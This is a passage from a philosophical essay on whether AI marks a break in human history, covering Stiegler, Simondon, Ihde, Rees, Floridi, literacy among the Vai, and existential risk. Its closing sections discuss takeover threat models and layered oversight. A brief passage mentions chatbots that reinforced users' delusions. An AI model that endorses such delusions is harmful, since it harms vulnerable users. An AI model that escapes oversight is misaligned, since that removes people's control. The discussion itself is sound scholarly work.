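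The biological part of this case is strong. Pavanini cites the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's argument that people could not survive on raw, unprocessed food. He also explains how widespread stone-chipping would favour people who were good at it, and so could gradually change the bodies of later generations. Stiegler's claim about foresight is weaker. He holds that foresight becomes more efficient but that a creature either has it or does not, which would make the first toolmakers fully human in this respect. This is hard to believe, because chimpanzees carry stones to nut trees, which seems to take some foresight. If foresight does come in degrees, people's dependence on their tools may too.

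Pavanini applies the thesis to AI. He argues that people feel diminished by a machine that seems to think only if they believe human thought existed before technology and apart from it. Scientific reasoning depends on writing, yet nobody thinks less of scientists for using libraries. He expects AI, likewise, to help form human thought rather than merely copy it.

### Simondon on culture and machines

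If tools helped to make human beings, it is odd that people regard machines as alien. Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher on whom Stiegler drew heavily, tried to explain this in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958). In its introduction, which the journal Laboreal reprinted in Spanish as *El modo de existencia de los objetos técnicos* (2018), he compares hostility to machines with xenophobia. He describes the machine as a stranger with something human inside, because its working parts are human gestures fixed in matter. He argues that educated people see meaning in a painting but only usefulness in a machine.

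According to Simondon, people hold two contradictory beliefs about machines. They think a machine is mere matter, but also that it is a robot that might turn on them, so they propose to keep it as a slave. For him the robot is a fiction, no more a machine than a statue is a living being. His remedy is education. In *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (trans. Malaspina and Rogove, 2017), he argues that people lose a stereotype of foreigners when they see how foreigners deal with one another, not only how foreigners deal with them. In the same way, people would understand machines better if they studied how machines work together.

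Simondon acknowledges that some of the hostility had a real cause. Before industry, workers held the tools and combined their use. Factory machines then took over this role, which he says was possible because workers had been filling a machine's place all along. Barthélémy (2012), in *Fifty Key Terms in the Works of Gilbert Simondon*, explains that the worker became the machine's assistant, a lower position than carrying tools. Simondon thought this bodily and mental alienation went deeper than the kind Marx had traced to private ownership. The sociologist Georges Friedmann, writing at about the same time, found this alienation in communist countries as well.

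Simondon wanted machines to take over the tools entirely, rather than hand them back to people, who would move up to repairing, supervising and coordinating the machines. He thought the information machines of the 1950s made this possible. A fully automatic machine is closed to outside information and can do only a few things, while a better machine leaves part of its functioning open so that it can respond to that information. Simondon argues that open machines need a person among them, as musicians need a conductor. People would thus return to the centre of production as interpreters between machines.

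Simondon could hardly have expected a machine as open as a language model, since his examples of what a computer might do were extracting cube roots and translating a simple text. Many office workers now do roughly what he described, carrying information between a chatbot and everything else. But he assumed that open machines would always need a human coordinator, and an AI agent can now divide up a task, give the parts to other agents and check the results. His attack on the myth of the robot, which Yuk Hui has brought into the debate about AI, is also somewhat weaker now, because an agent can work against people without having a soul or any ill will.

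### The empirical turn

Simondon had asked philosophers to learn how machines work. In the 1990s and 2000s, many philosophers began studying particular technologies, a change they named the "empirical turn". They found the classical philosophy of technology too gloomy and too abstract. Heidegger's concept of enframing, for example, does little to help a nurse understand what a new monitor will do to her ward.

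The American philosopher Don Ihde gave the turn its best-known method, postphenomenology. Phenomenology studies how the world appears in experience, and Ihde added that devices help determine how it appears. As Verbeek (2008) explains in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality*, a radio telescope detects radiation that no eye can see, so there is no unaided view of what its image shows. The device mediates, meaning that it helps determine what people perceive and what they can do about it.

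Pavanini summarises the four relations to technology that Ihde distinguished. People look through a telescope and stop noticing it (an embodiment relation), read a thermometer to learn about something else (a hermeneutic relation), treat a doll rather like another person (an alterity relation), and forget the ventilation system that keeps the air fresh (a background relation). Ihde also held that a technology has no single essence, because people can put it to several uses, though not to just any use. He therefore disagreed both with those who think tools are neutral and with those who think technology drives history by itself.

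### From the ultrasound scan to the chatbot

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek applied the method to pregnancy scans. He shows how much the scanner adds to what people usually think of as a simple view into the womb. It displays a fetus a few centimetres long at about the size of a newborn, floating free as if it had no mother around it. It can also reveal the sex, so the parents may choose a name. All this helps the parents see the fetus as a person.

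The scan also turns the fetus into a patient. When Verbeek wrote, Dutch clinics offered one scan at around eleven weeks, which could estimate the risk of Down's syndrome from the thickness of a fold in the neck, and another at twenty weeks to look for defects. Parents needed a further test to know for certain whether the fetus had Down's syndrome, and by his figures that test caused a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Parents who wanted only a due date might still find themselves trying to read the practitioner's face. The scan meant they had to decide about the life of their unborn child, and even refusing it was now a decision that others might call irresponsible. The technology did not settle what they decided, since the same image could encourage an abortion by revealing a defect or discourage one by showing a baby.

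This is a good analysis, but it attributes too much to the image. Dutch screening for Down's syndrome has since moved to a blood test, which produces no picture, and parents still have to decide. The need to decide evidently comes from the offer of a test and the law on abortion, though the scanner is what makes the baby look enlarged and solitary.

The same method applies to chatbots. Suppose a man wants to write to his sister after years of silence. He describes their quarrel to a chatbot, asks for a letter, and within seconds has one that is warm, fluent and fair to both sides. The quarrel now looks like a wording problem that can be solved. Just as the scanner shows a fetus apart from its mother, the chatbot shows him sentences that didn't come from someone who meant them. He becomes an editor who approves the letter or asks for a shorter one. The letter may be better than any he could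 have written himself, and without help he might not have written at all.

His sister is affected too, because she has to wonder whether the words are his. Once people suspect this, writing without help becomes a deliberate choice, much as refusing a scan did. A man who never uses a chatbot may end up mentioning that he wrote the letter himself.

### Whether AI strains the framework

The letter is hard to place in Ihde's scheme because it involves three of the four relations within a few minutes. The man talks to the chatbot as if to another person, reads its account of the quarrel as information, and then speaks through it to his sister. Gerlek and Weydner-Volkmann (2025) argue that ChatGPT fundamentally changes how people interact with technology, because such programs increasingly imitate the social habits of digital communication. *Machine Horizons*, a thesis from the University of Twente,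 Verbeek's former university, goes further, arguing that AI challenges the postphenomenological framework itself.

AI agents are harder for mediation theory to account for than chatbots are, because the theory describes how a device shapes somebody's experience. If a man's agent and his sister's agent negotiate the settlement of their mother's estate, neither sibling experiences the negotiation, so the theory has much less to describe. It could still describe how each sibling receives the result.

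Working case by case could also miss a threshold. If there is one, it might lie in the sum of many moderate changes, and a study of scans or letters would not measure that sum. As *Technological Mediation without Empirical Borders* describes the method's practical advice, philosophers should "accompany" technologies and work with designers to improve them, rather than concentrate on protecting people from harm. This advice assumes that people still control the design, and it is sensible as long as they do.

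Pavanini objects that Ihde and Verbeek have not fully given up the idea of a human being without technology. In a thought experiment, Ihde imagined such people living in a garden and eating fish and nuts. Pavanini asks how they caught the fish without technology. Verbeek thought that antidepressants and brain implants merge people with technology in a new way. Pavanini sees no difference in this respect between a modern antidepressant and a traditional medicinal infusion, or between an implant and a denture. He accepts that old and new devices differ substantially, but he does not accept that only the new ones physically alter human beings.

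### Whether every tool changes people equally

Pavanini's examples also show the weak point in the case for continuity. A denture and a brain implant may both alter the person who has them, but not necessarily to the same extent. People have always eaten, yet it still mattered a great deal when some of them took up farming. Originary technicity rules out a threshold at which tools first begin to shape humans, but not a break between one technical way of life and another.

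If anything, this view makes such a break easier to imagine. On the instrumental view, a new tool leaves its user much as before, but if tools help to make people what they are, a sufficiently different tool might make them into something else. Stiegler accepted this implication. He writes of the human being that "what begins must finish", and raises the possibility that the end has already come.

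Stiegler's later work is full of warnings about technology. He came to describe it as a *pharmakon*, a Greek word for both medicine and poison, because it can give people abilities and also take them away. Velardi, in *Apertura originaria alla tecnica dell'umano e pericolo della regressione in Bernard Stiegler*, assigns this idea to the second period of Stiegler's thought and tries to join it to his earlier account of human origins. The two connect fairly directly, since people who keep their memory in things outside the body can lose it. Plato had already made this point about writing, in a dialogue where an Egyptian king warns that those who learn to write will stop using their memories.

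Stiegler calls this loss "proletarianisation". He borrowed the word from Marx but defined it by knowledge instead of income, so that a proletarian is anyone whose knowledge has passed into a machine or system they merely serve. Weavers were the first, when their manual skill passed into the loom. In the twentieth century, he argued, consumers lost the knowledge of how to live, as marketing and broadcasting took over deciding how they ate, spent their evenings and raised their children. More recently, people who work with theories had lost their knowledge too. His example was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, who told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. Stiegler thought Greenspan no longer understood the automated financial system he had helped to oversee.

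The term can be stretched too far. Few drivers could repair a gearbox, and most don't miss the knowledge. Stiegler needs a way to say which knowledge people should keep, and "the knowledge of how to live" is rather vague. But his account does give a usable test, which is whether people can take back the knowledge they have handed to a tool and add to it. Writing moved memory out of the body, and schools then made this possible by teaching children to read and write. The weaver who tended a power loom had no similar way to regain his skill. A chatbot could work either way. The man with the estranged sister might study the letter and write the next one himself, or he might never write another. Researchers have begun to measure losses of skill among doctors and students who rely on AI.

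*Technics and Time* also assumes that humans make the changes to their tools, and this assumption matters more for the long run. Stiegler writes that although early tools guided their makers, the human "undoubtedly remains the agent of differentiation". People copied earlier hand-axes with slight changes, and over hundreds of thousands of years people and tools changed each other. If AI systems came to design their successors with little human help, people would drop out of that process, much as they would drop out of the ordering that Heidegger described. Technology would go on changing people, perhaps faster than ever, but the two would no longer develop together, so originary technicity would then be a reason to expect a break.

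## The view that AI ends the modern idea of the human being

Stiegler thought there had never been a human being without technology, but many people have seen humans as creatures with minds who stand apart from the mindless machines they build. In *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, an interview published in the magazine Noema in February 2025, the philosopher Tobias Rees argues that AI is undermining this idea. He thinks a period of almost 400 years is ending, or appears to be. On this view, people's idea of themselves can end without anyone dying or losing power.

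### Rees's argument

Rees holds that a clear-cut distinction between humans and machines first appeared in the 1630s. It defined humans as living beings with intelligence and an inner life, able to change and develop, and machines as lifeless, closed things that could do only what their construction made them do. Rees is probably referring to René Descartes, whose *Discourse on the Method* (1637) proposed two ways of telling a person from a machine in human shape. First, the machine would never put words together to answer whatever people said to it. Second, it might do some things better than any person but would fail at others, because its parts would suit only certain situations, while reason can deal with every kind.

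Rees claims that between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries people invented almost all the terms for what is truly human and based them on this contrast. He lists seventeen such terms, including agency, creativity, language, politics, truth and understanding.

From the 1950s to the early 2000s, most AI was symbolic, which means that engineers stored knowledge as symbols and gave the computer rules for deriving answers. These programs failed in situations that no rule covered, and Rees regards them as closed machines of the old kind. Today's systems learn from data and can answer questions that are new to them. Rees credits them with some room for decision, though he doesn't think they are alive or have an inner life as people have understood it. So they share qualities with both sides of the contrast and belong to neither. In *Non-Human Words* (2022), he had already made a similar case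 about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT.

Rees concludes that the concepts people built on the contrast between humans and machines are now insufficient. People used to think that only something alive, with a sense of self, could be an agent. If an AI system is an agent without being alive or conscious, then agency requires neither life nor consciousness, and the same may be true of creativity, language and intelligence. Whether these systems really act or understand is a separate dispute. Rees thinks people can no longer sort everything into either human or machine, and he welcomes this, but he doesn't conclude that humans are machines.

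Rees compares people who doubt that AI is really intelligent to pelicans insisting that only pelicans really know how to fly. He suspects they are nostalgic for a time when humans thought theirs was the only intelligence. But the comparison assumes that AI is intelligent, which is what the doubters dispute, whereas everyone already agrees that other birds fly.

### Whether the contrast ever held

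Rees's history of the vocabulary is overstated. Plato wrote about truth and knowledge, and Aristotle about politics, some two thousand years before Descartes. Aristotle contrasted human beings with beasts and gods. "Consciousness" fits Rees's account better, because philosophers gave the word its modern sense in the seventeenth century. Even philosophers who agree that the modern idea of the human is recent disagree about its date. Michel Foucault, who ended *The Order of Things* (1966) by imagining that "man" might vanish like a face drawn in sand, dated the idea to around 1800.

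People also disputed the distinction from the start. An essay in Aeon counts the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, a contemporary of Descartes, among those who claimed that human beings are nothing but machines. The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie argued the case at length in *Man a Machine* (1747), pointing to how fever, opium and hunger alter thought. If educated Europeans were already reading this in the 1740s, it is hard to see how AI could have broken the distinction.

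Rees describes symbolic AI as an attempt to explain everything human in terms of machines, which provoked the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle to insist that humans are more than that. Both sides kept the contrast between humans and machines and argued about where humans belonged. Perhaps La Mettrie also kept the contrast and only moved humans to the machine side. But he called the human body a machine that winds its own springs, and he thought that matter, suitably organised, could feel and think. Such a machine differs from the lifeless, closed one that Rees describes, and already falls somewhere between the two categories. The idea of an in-between case is therefore old, although AI has made it much harder to ignore because people can now hold a conversation with it.

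Even if machines share a human quality, it doesn't follow that the concept of that quality no longer holds. Physicists kept the word "atom", which comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, after they had split one. Similarly, a music critic who decides that a program has written a good song can still call songs creative or dull by the same standards as before. Rees's conclusion follows only where being human is part of what a concept means, as in American copyright law, which requires a human author. That probably isn't the case for most of the seventeen entries, so his argument supports revising many concepts one at a time but doesn't establish a rupture.

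### A fourth blow to human self-importance

A related argument compares AI with earlier scientific discoveries. Sigmund Freud wrote in 1917 that science had dealt three blows to human self-love. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, Darwin placed humans among the animals, and Freud's psychoanalysis showed that people are not masters of their own minds. Each was a decentring, meaning that humans lost a privileged place in their picture of the world.

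Floridi (2014), in *The Fourth Revolution*, admits that Freud's story of three blows to human pride was rather self-serving, and lets readers replace psychoanalysis with neuroscience if they prefer. He then adds a fourth blow. After Freud, people could still believe, as the French philosopher Blaise Pascal did, that all human dignity consists in thinking. Pascal had himself built a calculating machine to help his father, a tax official, and saw no conflict between the machine and this belief. In 1651 Hobbes connected thinking with calculation by defining reason as "reckoning", the adding and subtracting of names. If thinking is reckoning, and a machine can reckon, then people aren't the only ones who can think.

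Floridi's fourth revolution is the information revolution, which he traces to the mathematician Alan Turing. As evidence he cites the word "computer", which for about two hundred years meant a person who did calculations. By the time Turing wrote his classic paper on machine intelligence, he had to specify "human computer" when he meant a person. Floridi argues that people are learning to see themselves as "inforgs", informational organisms that share an environment of information with other agents, some of them artificial. When someone dials a number by speaking to a phone, for example, person and phone work in the same environment, though the person's body is unchanged. He does not mean implants or gene editing.

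In *Artificial Intelligence as the Fourth Decentering Revolution*, Cambria, Mao and colleagues (2026) count AI as the fourth such revolution. The last author is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. The paper credits the idea to Freud, and cites a later book by Floridi but not his *The Fourth Revolution*.

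The two accounts differ over which machines did the decentring. For Floridi, any device counts if it processes information logically better than people do, including a chess program or an autopilot, and he denies that such devices are intelligent in the way people are. Cambria and colleagues think logic was the wrong place to look. For them the revolution lies in neural networks that model human intuition, and they illustrate it with a puzzle. Suppose that either all cats are male and all dogs female, or the reverse. Logic can't choose between these absurd options, yet most men in Western culture, they say, find it obvious that the dogs are male, because their mental pattern for a dog is closer to their pattern for a man. A neural network represents things in a similar way. (The example also shows that what people call intuition can be a stereotype.)

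Floridi's account also differs from that of Cambria and colleagues on what people have lost. Floridi argues that people have lost their monopoly on processing information and gained a new description of themselves in exchange. Cambria and colleagues argue that people have lost first place in intelligence, and advise them to base their dignity on something else. The two accounts also date the change differently, since Floridi's has it beginning with Turing in the mid-twentieth century and continuing with today's AI, while Cambria and colleagues think it is happening now.

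The historical pattern behind both versions is less certain than it looks. Dennis Danielson argued in *The Great Copernican Cliché* (2001) that before Copernicus, the centre of the universe was seen as the bottom, where heavy and dirty matter collected, rather than as a place of honour. Galileo treated the Earth's removal from it as a promotion. The idea that Copernicus humiliated humanity seems to be largely a later interpretation.

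More importantly, a change in how people see themselves need not change how they live. After Copernicus published his theory in 1543, farmers sowed and harvested much as they had before. Cambria and colleagues reply that the earlier blows mostly altered beliefs and took long study to absorb, while people meet AI every day in translation, recommendations and predictive text, and it affects their work and standing. That is true, but these practical effects would be the same if nobody had ever thought humans were special. A translator who loses her clients to a program, for example, loses them because the program is cheap.

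Cambria and colleagues also treat disagreement as a psychological defence. They write that treating AI as a mere tool is denial, and that imagining it as a rival super-agent is "catastrophic projection". This argument has the same weakness as Rees's talk of nostalgia, because a defensive person can still be right. The charge of projection also seems to apply to Hinton, who signed a public statement in 2023 about the risk of human extinction from AI.

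The comparison with Copernicus has spread beyond these authors. *Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Harvard opened a yearlong series of panels on what makes people distinctively human in the "Copernican moment" of AI. The two panellists disagreed about whether humans had a special place to lose. Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback program at the AI company Anthropic, said that the human mind is not different in kind from a monkey's or a reptile's, and that the idea of the mind as a computer had always attracted him. For someone with this view, AI leaves the idea of the human much as it was. Kernion did see one large difference between people and language models. A person carries a lifetime of experience into each moment, whereas a model starts afresh with every conversation, though he joked that a human life might just be one very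 long conversation. Ken Archer of Microsoft thought human reason was distinct, and appealed to Heidegger's idea that people find themselves thrown into a world that was there before them.

### Writing and the Axial Age

Rees has a better answer to the objection that only people's self-images are changing. He holds that concepts shape all experience, so people who acquire a new idea of the mind develop a different kind of inner life. He gives the invention of writing as an example.

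The German philosopher Karl Jaspers used the term "Axial Age" for the centuries between about 800 and 200 BC, when Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers appeared. Nathan Gardels, who interviewed Rees for Noema, cites the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that writing made this age possible by letting people step back from the stories of their tribe and reflect on lasting texts. When Gardels asked whether AI might bring about a second such age, Rees answered, "If we are lucky, the answer is yes."

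Rees relies on *The Discovery of the Mind*, in which the classicist Bruno Snell argued that Homer had no general word for the mind. Homer's *thymos* is something like a passion that overcomes a person, *noos* has to do with perceiving, and *psyche* mostly means breath. A vocabulary for inner life emerged gradually afterwards, and the poet Sappho was among the first to explore individual feeling. Rees thinks people invented the mind more than they discovered it, and that writing was key to this.

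Later scholars tried to explain how. The anthropologist Jack Goody, writing with Ian Watt, started from the way memory works in societies without writing. *Rethinking the Goody Myth* (Cole and Cole, 2006) summarises their argument that people in these societies forget whatever no longer matters to them, so their account of the past keeps changing to suit the present. Goody and Watt argued that writing fixes statements, so readers can compare them and notice contradictions. The classicist Eric Havelock gave most of the credit to the Greek alphabet, which he thought encouraged a habit of abstract analysis. Walter Ong argued that setting words out in space, as print does, helped individuals to see themselves as separate from the group.

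The argument from Homer's vocabulary is open to doubt. The philosopher Bernard Williams objected in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that Homer's characters plainly deliberate and decide, even if they lack words for doing so. When Odysseus lies awake in his own hall, he tells his heart to bear up and wait, which suggests that he has an inner life.

### Literacy among the Vai of Liberia

Psychologists can test part of the claim that writing changes minds. In the 1960s, Patricia Greenfield found that Wolof children in Senegal who went to school sorted objects more flexibly and explained their reasons better than those who did not. She and Jerome Bruner took this as evidence that writing promotes abstract thought. But the schoolchildren had learned much besides reading, so other parts of their schooling might have caused the difference.

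The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. The Vai, a people of north-west Liberia, had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. They passed it on outside school, usually through a friend or relative who taught the learner to read and write letters. According to *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by Cole's own laboratory, LCHC, about 20 per cent of the Vai could read this script, 16 per cent had some Arabic, mostly for reading the Qur'an, and about 6 per cent had learned to read English at school. Scribner and Cole could therefore compare unschooled people who could read with unschooled people who could not.

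Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Literacy without Schooling*, report what they found, three years before their book on the study, *The Psychology of Literacy*. They gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those in the earlier research. People who had been to school did better. People who could read only Vai did no better than people who could not read at all. (Cole and Cole mention one exception, an advantage in sorting geometric figures by more than one feature.)

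Scribner and Cole tested whether literacy makes people more aware of language itself by asking them to define words, reason from syllogisms and judge grammar. Readers of Vai were slightly better at a few tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence, probably because people who wrote letters often discussed whether a phrase was proper Vai. But success at one task hardly predicted success at another, which counts against a single underlying ability.

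After a year of this, the researchers began designing tests around what they saw people do with the script. The Vai used it mainly for letters, but also for business records and lists of funeral gifts. A farmer told them that a good letter must first make the reader understand that it will inform him of something. So the researchers taught people a simple board game, in which two players race counters across coloured stripes, and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. Readers of Vai gave far more information than non-readers, both face to face and in a dictated letter, and almost always began by saying what sort of game it was.

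Vai writers leave no gaps between words and do not mark tone, so readers often say strings of syllables aloud until they make sense. In another test, the researchers played recordings of sentences broken into syllables, and experienced Vai readers understood them better than anyone else. They had no advantage when the breaks fell between words.

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy had psychological effects, but that they were "all highly specific to activities with the Vai script". On every test, some people who could not read did as well as those who could. Most of the Vai who could read had chosen to learn, so even the narrow effects may partly reflect existing differences between them and the others. This self-selection makes the absence of wider effects more convincing, because keen learners might well have outscored the others even if literacy had no effect.

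The study is strong evidence that learning to read does not by itself make a person think more abstractly, but it is much weaker evidence about ancient Greece. Goody replied, as Cole and Cole report, that psychological tests detect literacy's short-term effects on individuals, whereas its important effects build up over generations as a society accumulates texts and ways of using them. The Vai had no tradition of producing texts for a wide readership. Scribner and Cole themselves warned against confusing literacy's effects over history with its effects on one person.

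Rees says that Goody, Havelock and Ong all came to more or less the same conclusion about writing, but Goody was more cautious. When the anthropologist Kathleen Gough pointed out that widespread literacy in China and India had not had the effects he described in Greece, Goody agreed that writing was a necessary but not sufficient cause. He also found critical thinkers in societies without writing, including in Ghana. His reply preserves the comparison between AI and writing but weakens Rees's case. If writing transformed people only where schools, argument and a reading public went with it, then AI may or may not transform them, depending on what people build around it.

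Rees partly accepts this. He wants philosophers to work beside engineers in new laboratories, modelled on the Bauhaus, the German design school that sought forms suited to steel and glass. He hopes they will build AI that opens up spaces of thought "that we humans could travel but not produce on our own". This idea draws on how a language model learns. In training, the model forms what engineers call a latent space, a map with many dimensions in which the distance between words reflects how they are related in the training text. With the AI Rees imagines, people would have ideas that no human could have had before, and nobody could say where the human mind ended and the AI began. He distinguishes this from handing all thinking over to machines.

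A similar change has happened in the board game Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million moves by professional players and found that their decisions became better and more novel after programs surpassed them. As with the Vai, the gain appeared in the activity people had practised. A new kind of mind would require many such gains in many fields. It may be a long time before anyone can tell whether one has formed, just as Jaspers described the Axial Age in 1949, more than two thousand years after it ended.

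### The death of an idea and the death of people

Some writers regard the end of the modern human being as a kind of death. In *The Future of AI*, Pellecchia (2025) borrows the philosopher Ernst Cassirer's definition of the human being as the animal that lives by symbols, and adds that this animal knows it will die. He thinks people become individuals above all through the death of someone they love, which shows them that they too will die.

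Pellecchia's example is Jang Ji-sung, a South Korean mother who put on a virtual-reality headset and met a likeness of her dead daughter, Nayeon. The likeness told her it was no longer ill, lay down to sleep and turned into a butterfly. Pellecchia fears that people will come to accept simulations as good enough to replace the dead, and so lose the encounter with death that made them who they were. He also rejects the idea of the human as an "inforg", or informational organism, because he thinks it turns a mortal body into information. One can share his unease but doubt his example, since the mother was comforted because she knew her daughter was dead, and mourners have long kept photographs and talked at gravesides.

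Pellecchia is clear that he means the death of this idea of the human, not of the biological species. Yet he presents his account as a diagnosis of the 2023 statement, signed by Hinton, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement is about survival. The modern idea of the human could disappear while the population grew, so his argument gives no reason to expect extinction.

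Living through such a change may still cause distress. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes people losing the stable basis on which they usually judge what is real. The experience combines sudden doubt about what kinds of things exist, disagreement about whom to trust, and a feeling that everything is urgent because something enormous is about to happen. People can develop it from the news without ever using a chatbot, or from long conversations with one, and each route may make them more susceptible to the other.

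On this view, we are in the interval before things settle, if they ever do. Anthropologists call such an interval "liminal", as in the middle of a rite of passage, when a boy has left childhood but the elders have not yet made him a man. The word suits the mood, but a rite has a known end and the people around the boy have been through it themselves, while nobody has yet been through the whole transition to AI.

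Pollak and colleagues treat reports of delusions in chatbot users, some of whom have been hospitalised or died by suicide, as an early sign of a much wider and milder disturbance. If they are right, changes in our concepts do change people's lives. But the cases don't establish this, because the chatbots had endorsed and elaborated users' false beliefs, which could do harm even in a society whose idea of the human was secure. No one knows how common the milder disturbance is, and it will be hard to measure because they count both doubt and confident opinions about AI among its possible symptoms.

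They also suggest, as a hypothesis for research, that older people may find the change more unsettling because they grew up with a firmer line between persons and machines. Younger people, who have known talking software since childhood, would have less to adjust to. In that case the disorientation may pass as one generation replaces another, even if the old idea of the human does not return.

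## The view that AI ends human control of the future

Some philosophers and computer scientists fear that people will lose the ability to decide their own future, because AI systems will replace humans as the most capable agents on Earth. Humans run the planet because they plan, invent and cooperate better than other animals, many of which are stronger. If machines came to do these things better than people, humanity's future could depend on what the machines do, as the future of gorillas now depends on what humans do.

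This is the threshold view at its most literal. People who are in charge can usually undo a bad change, but they can't undo the loss of being in charge. The change would also be deep, since no society has ever lived with agents more capable than human beings, apart from the gods it believed in. (That exception is one reason why critics call the argument religion in secular form.)

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

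In 2013, Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". In *The Precipice* (2020), Bostrom's Oxford colleague Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He included extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. By either definition, an existential catastrophe could happen without killing anyone.

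Bostrom writes of threats to intelligent life that began on Earth, which might include AI. If machines killed everybody and then built an admirable civilisation of their own, one could argue that nothing on his list had happened. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, deliberately writes of "humanity" instead, because most people in the debate are worried about humans.

### The last invention

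The British statistician I. J. Good published the central argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Much of the later literature is about that condition.

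Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument in steps:

1. There will be AI, here meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a person.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+, which is more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++, which is as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. (This is the weakest premise.)
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

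Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the next two. He also qualified every step with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a ban prevents it.

The first premise looks much more likely to be true than it did in 2010. Chalmers supports the second with the idea of an extendible method, which LessWrong's *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence* explains as a method that engineers can improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't simply adjust the process to produce more of it. Programmers can improve nearly all software, so it would be odd if they couldn't improve the method that produced human-level AI.

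The third premise requires more, because each gain in intelligence has to lead to further gains that do not shrink too quickly. If the first redesign adds 10 per cent to the original level of intelligence, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, the machines improve for ever but the total gain never reaches 20 per cent. Chalmers therefore has to assume that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

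That premise may be false, since research often gets harder once people have made the easy discoveries. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A defender of the premise can reply that developers can copy an AI researcher for the cost of running the copy, so the number of researchers might grow as fast as the problems get harder, until developers run out of chips. Nobody yet knows which effect will be larger.

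The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of IEET, a think tank, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The published paper is more careful. In it, Chalmers argues that he can do without a general measure of intelligence as long as there is some ability that helps its owner build systems with more of that ability, and that goes along with other abilities people care about. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate.

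### Four ways to survive

Good's argument concludes that machines will become very powerful, but not that they will cause a disaster. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines an argument that goes further. Its first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and its second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, so the three philosophers ask how people might survive the next few thousand years, and they identify four main ways.

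AI might never become powerful enough to end human control of the future because the science is too hard, a possibility Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau. AI agents now carry out long tasks, which makes it hard to maintain some sceptics' argument that larger language models will never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, since millions of human-level systems might control weapons and much of the economy.

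A cultural plateau would come from a worldwide ban. Each government and company would have to give up a large prize while fearing that its rivals would take it. A serious accident might persuade them. American utilities started hardly any new reactors for decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although it injured nobody. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and no country has banned them. The possibility of a ban also has an awkward consequence, which is that engineers who prevent a moderate accident may prevent the ban it would have caused. (Cappelen and colleagues don't suggest causing accidents, only being ready to use them.)

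If extremely powerful AI arrives, humanity could survive because the AI has no goal that destroying people would serve. This alignment story doesn't require the AI to be benevolent. It could, for example, pursue only obscure mathematics and use few resources. But companies would have little use for such an AI and would go on to build others that work for them, compete with their rivals, and need land and energy. In the last story, oversight, people reliably detect and disable any dangerous system. But every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as the person who must shut the system down, and small risks add up over thousands of years.

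Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define "survival" in an unusual way. They count humanity as failing to survive if it dies out, if its numbers collapse for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. Humanity still survives, by this definition, if AI takes over government but leaves people a good deal of freedom in private life. Anyone who thinks losing control of the future is itself the threshold will find this definition too broad, and will think crossing that threshold more likely than destruction.

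### How the chances combine

To estimate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection. They ask how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these probabilities. One of their imaginary forecasters, who has most faith in alignment, would calculate as follows.

| Layer | Chance that it saves humanity | Chance that it fails | Risk left after this layer |
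|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ban | 20% | 80% | 72% |
| Alignment | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Oversight | 40% | 60% | 21.6% |

The risk of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The result ranges from 66 per cent for a pessimist who gives every layer one chance in ten of working to 0.01 per cent for an optimist who gives every layer nine in ten. Because the inputs are guesses, the method is better for finding where two people disagree than for deciding who is right. Cappelen and colleagues still think it is hard to defend a figure below 5 per cent.

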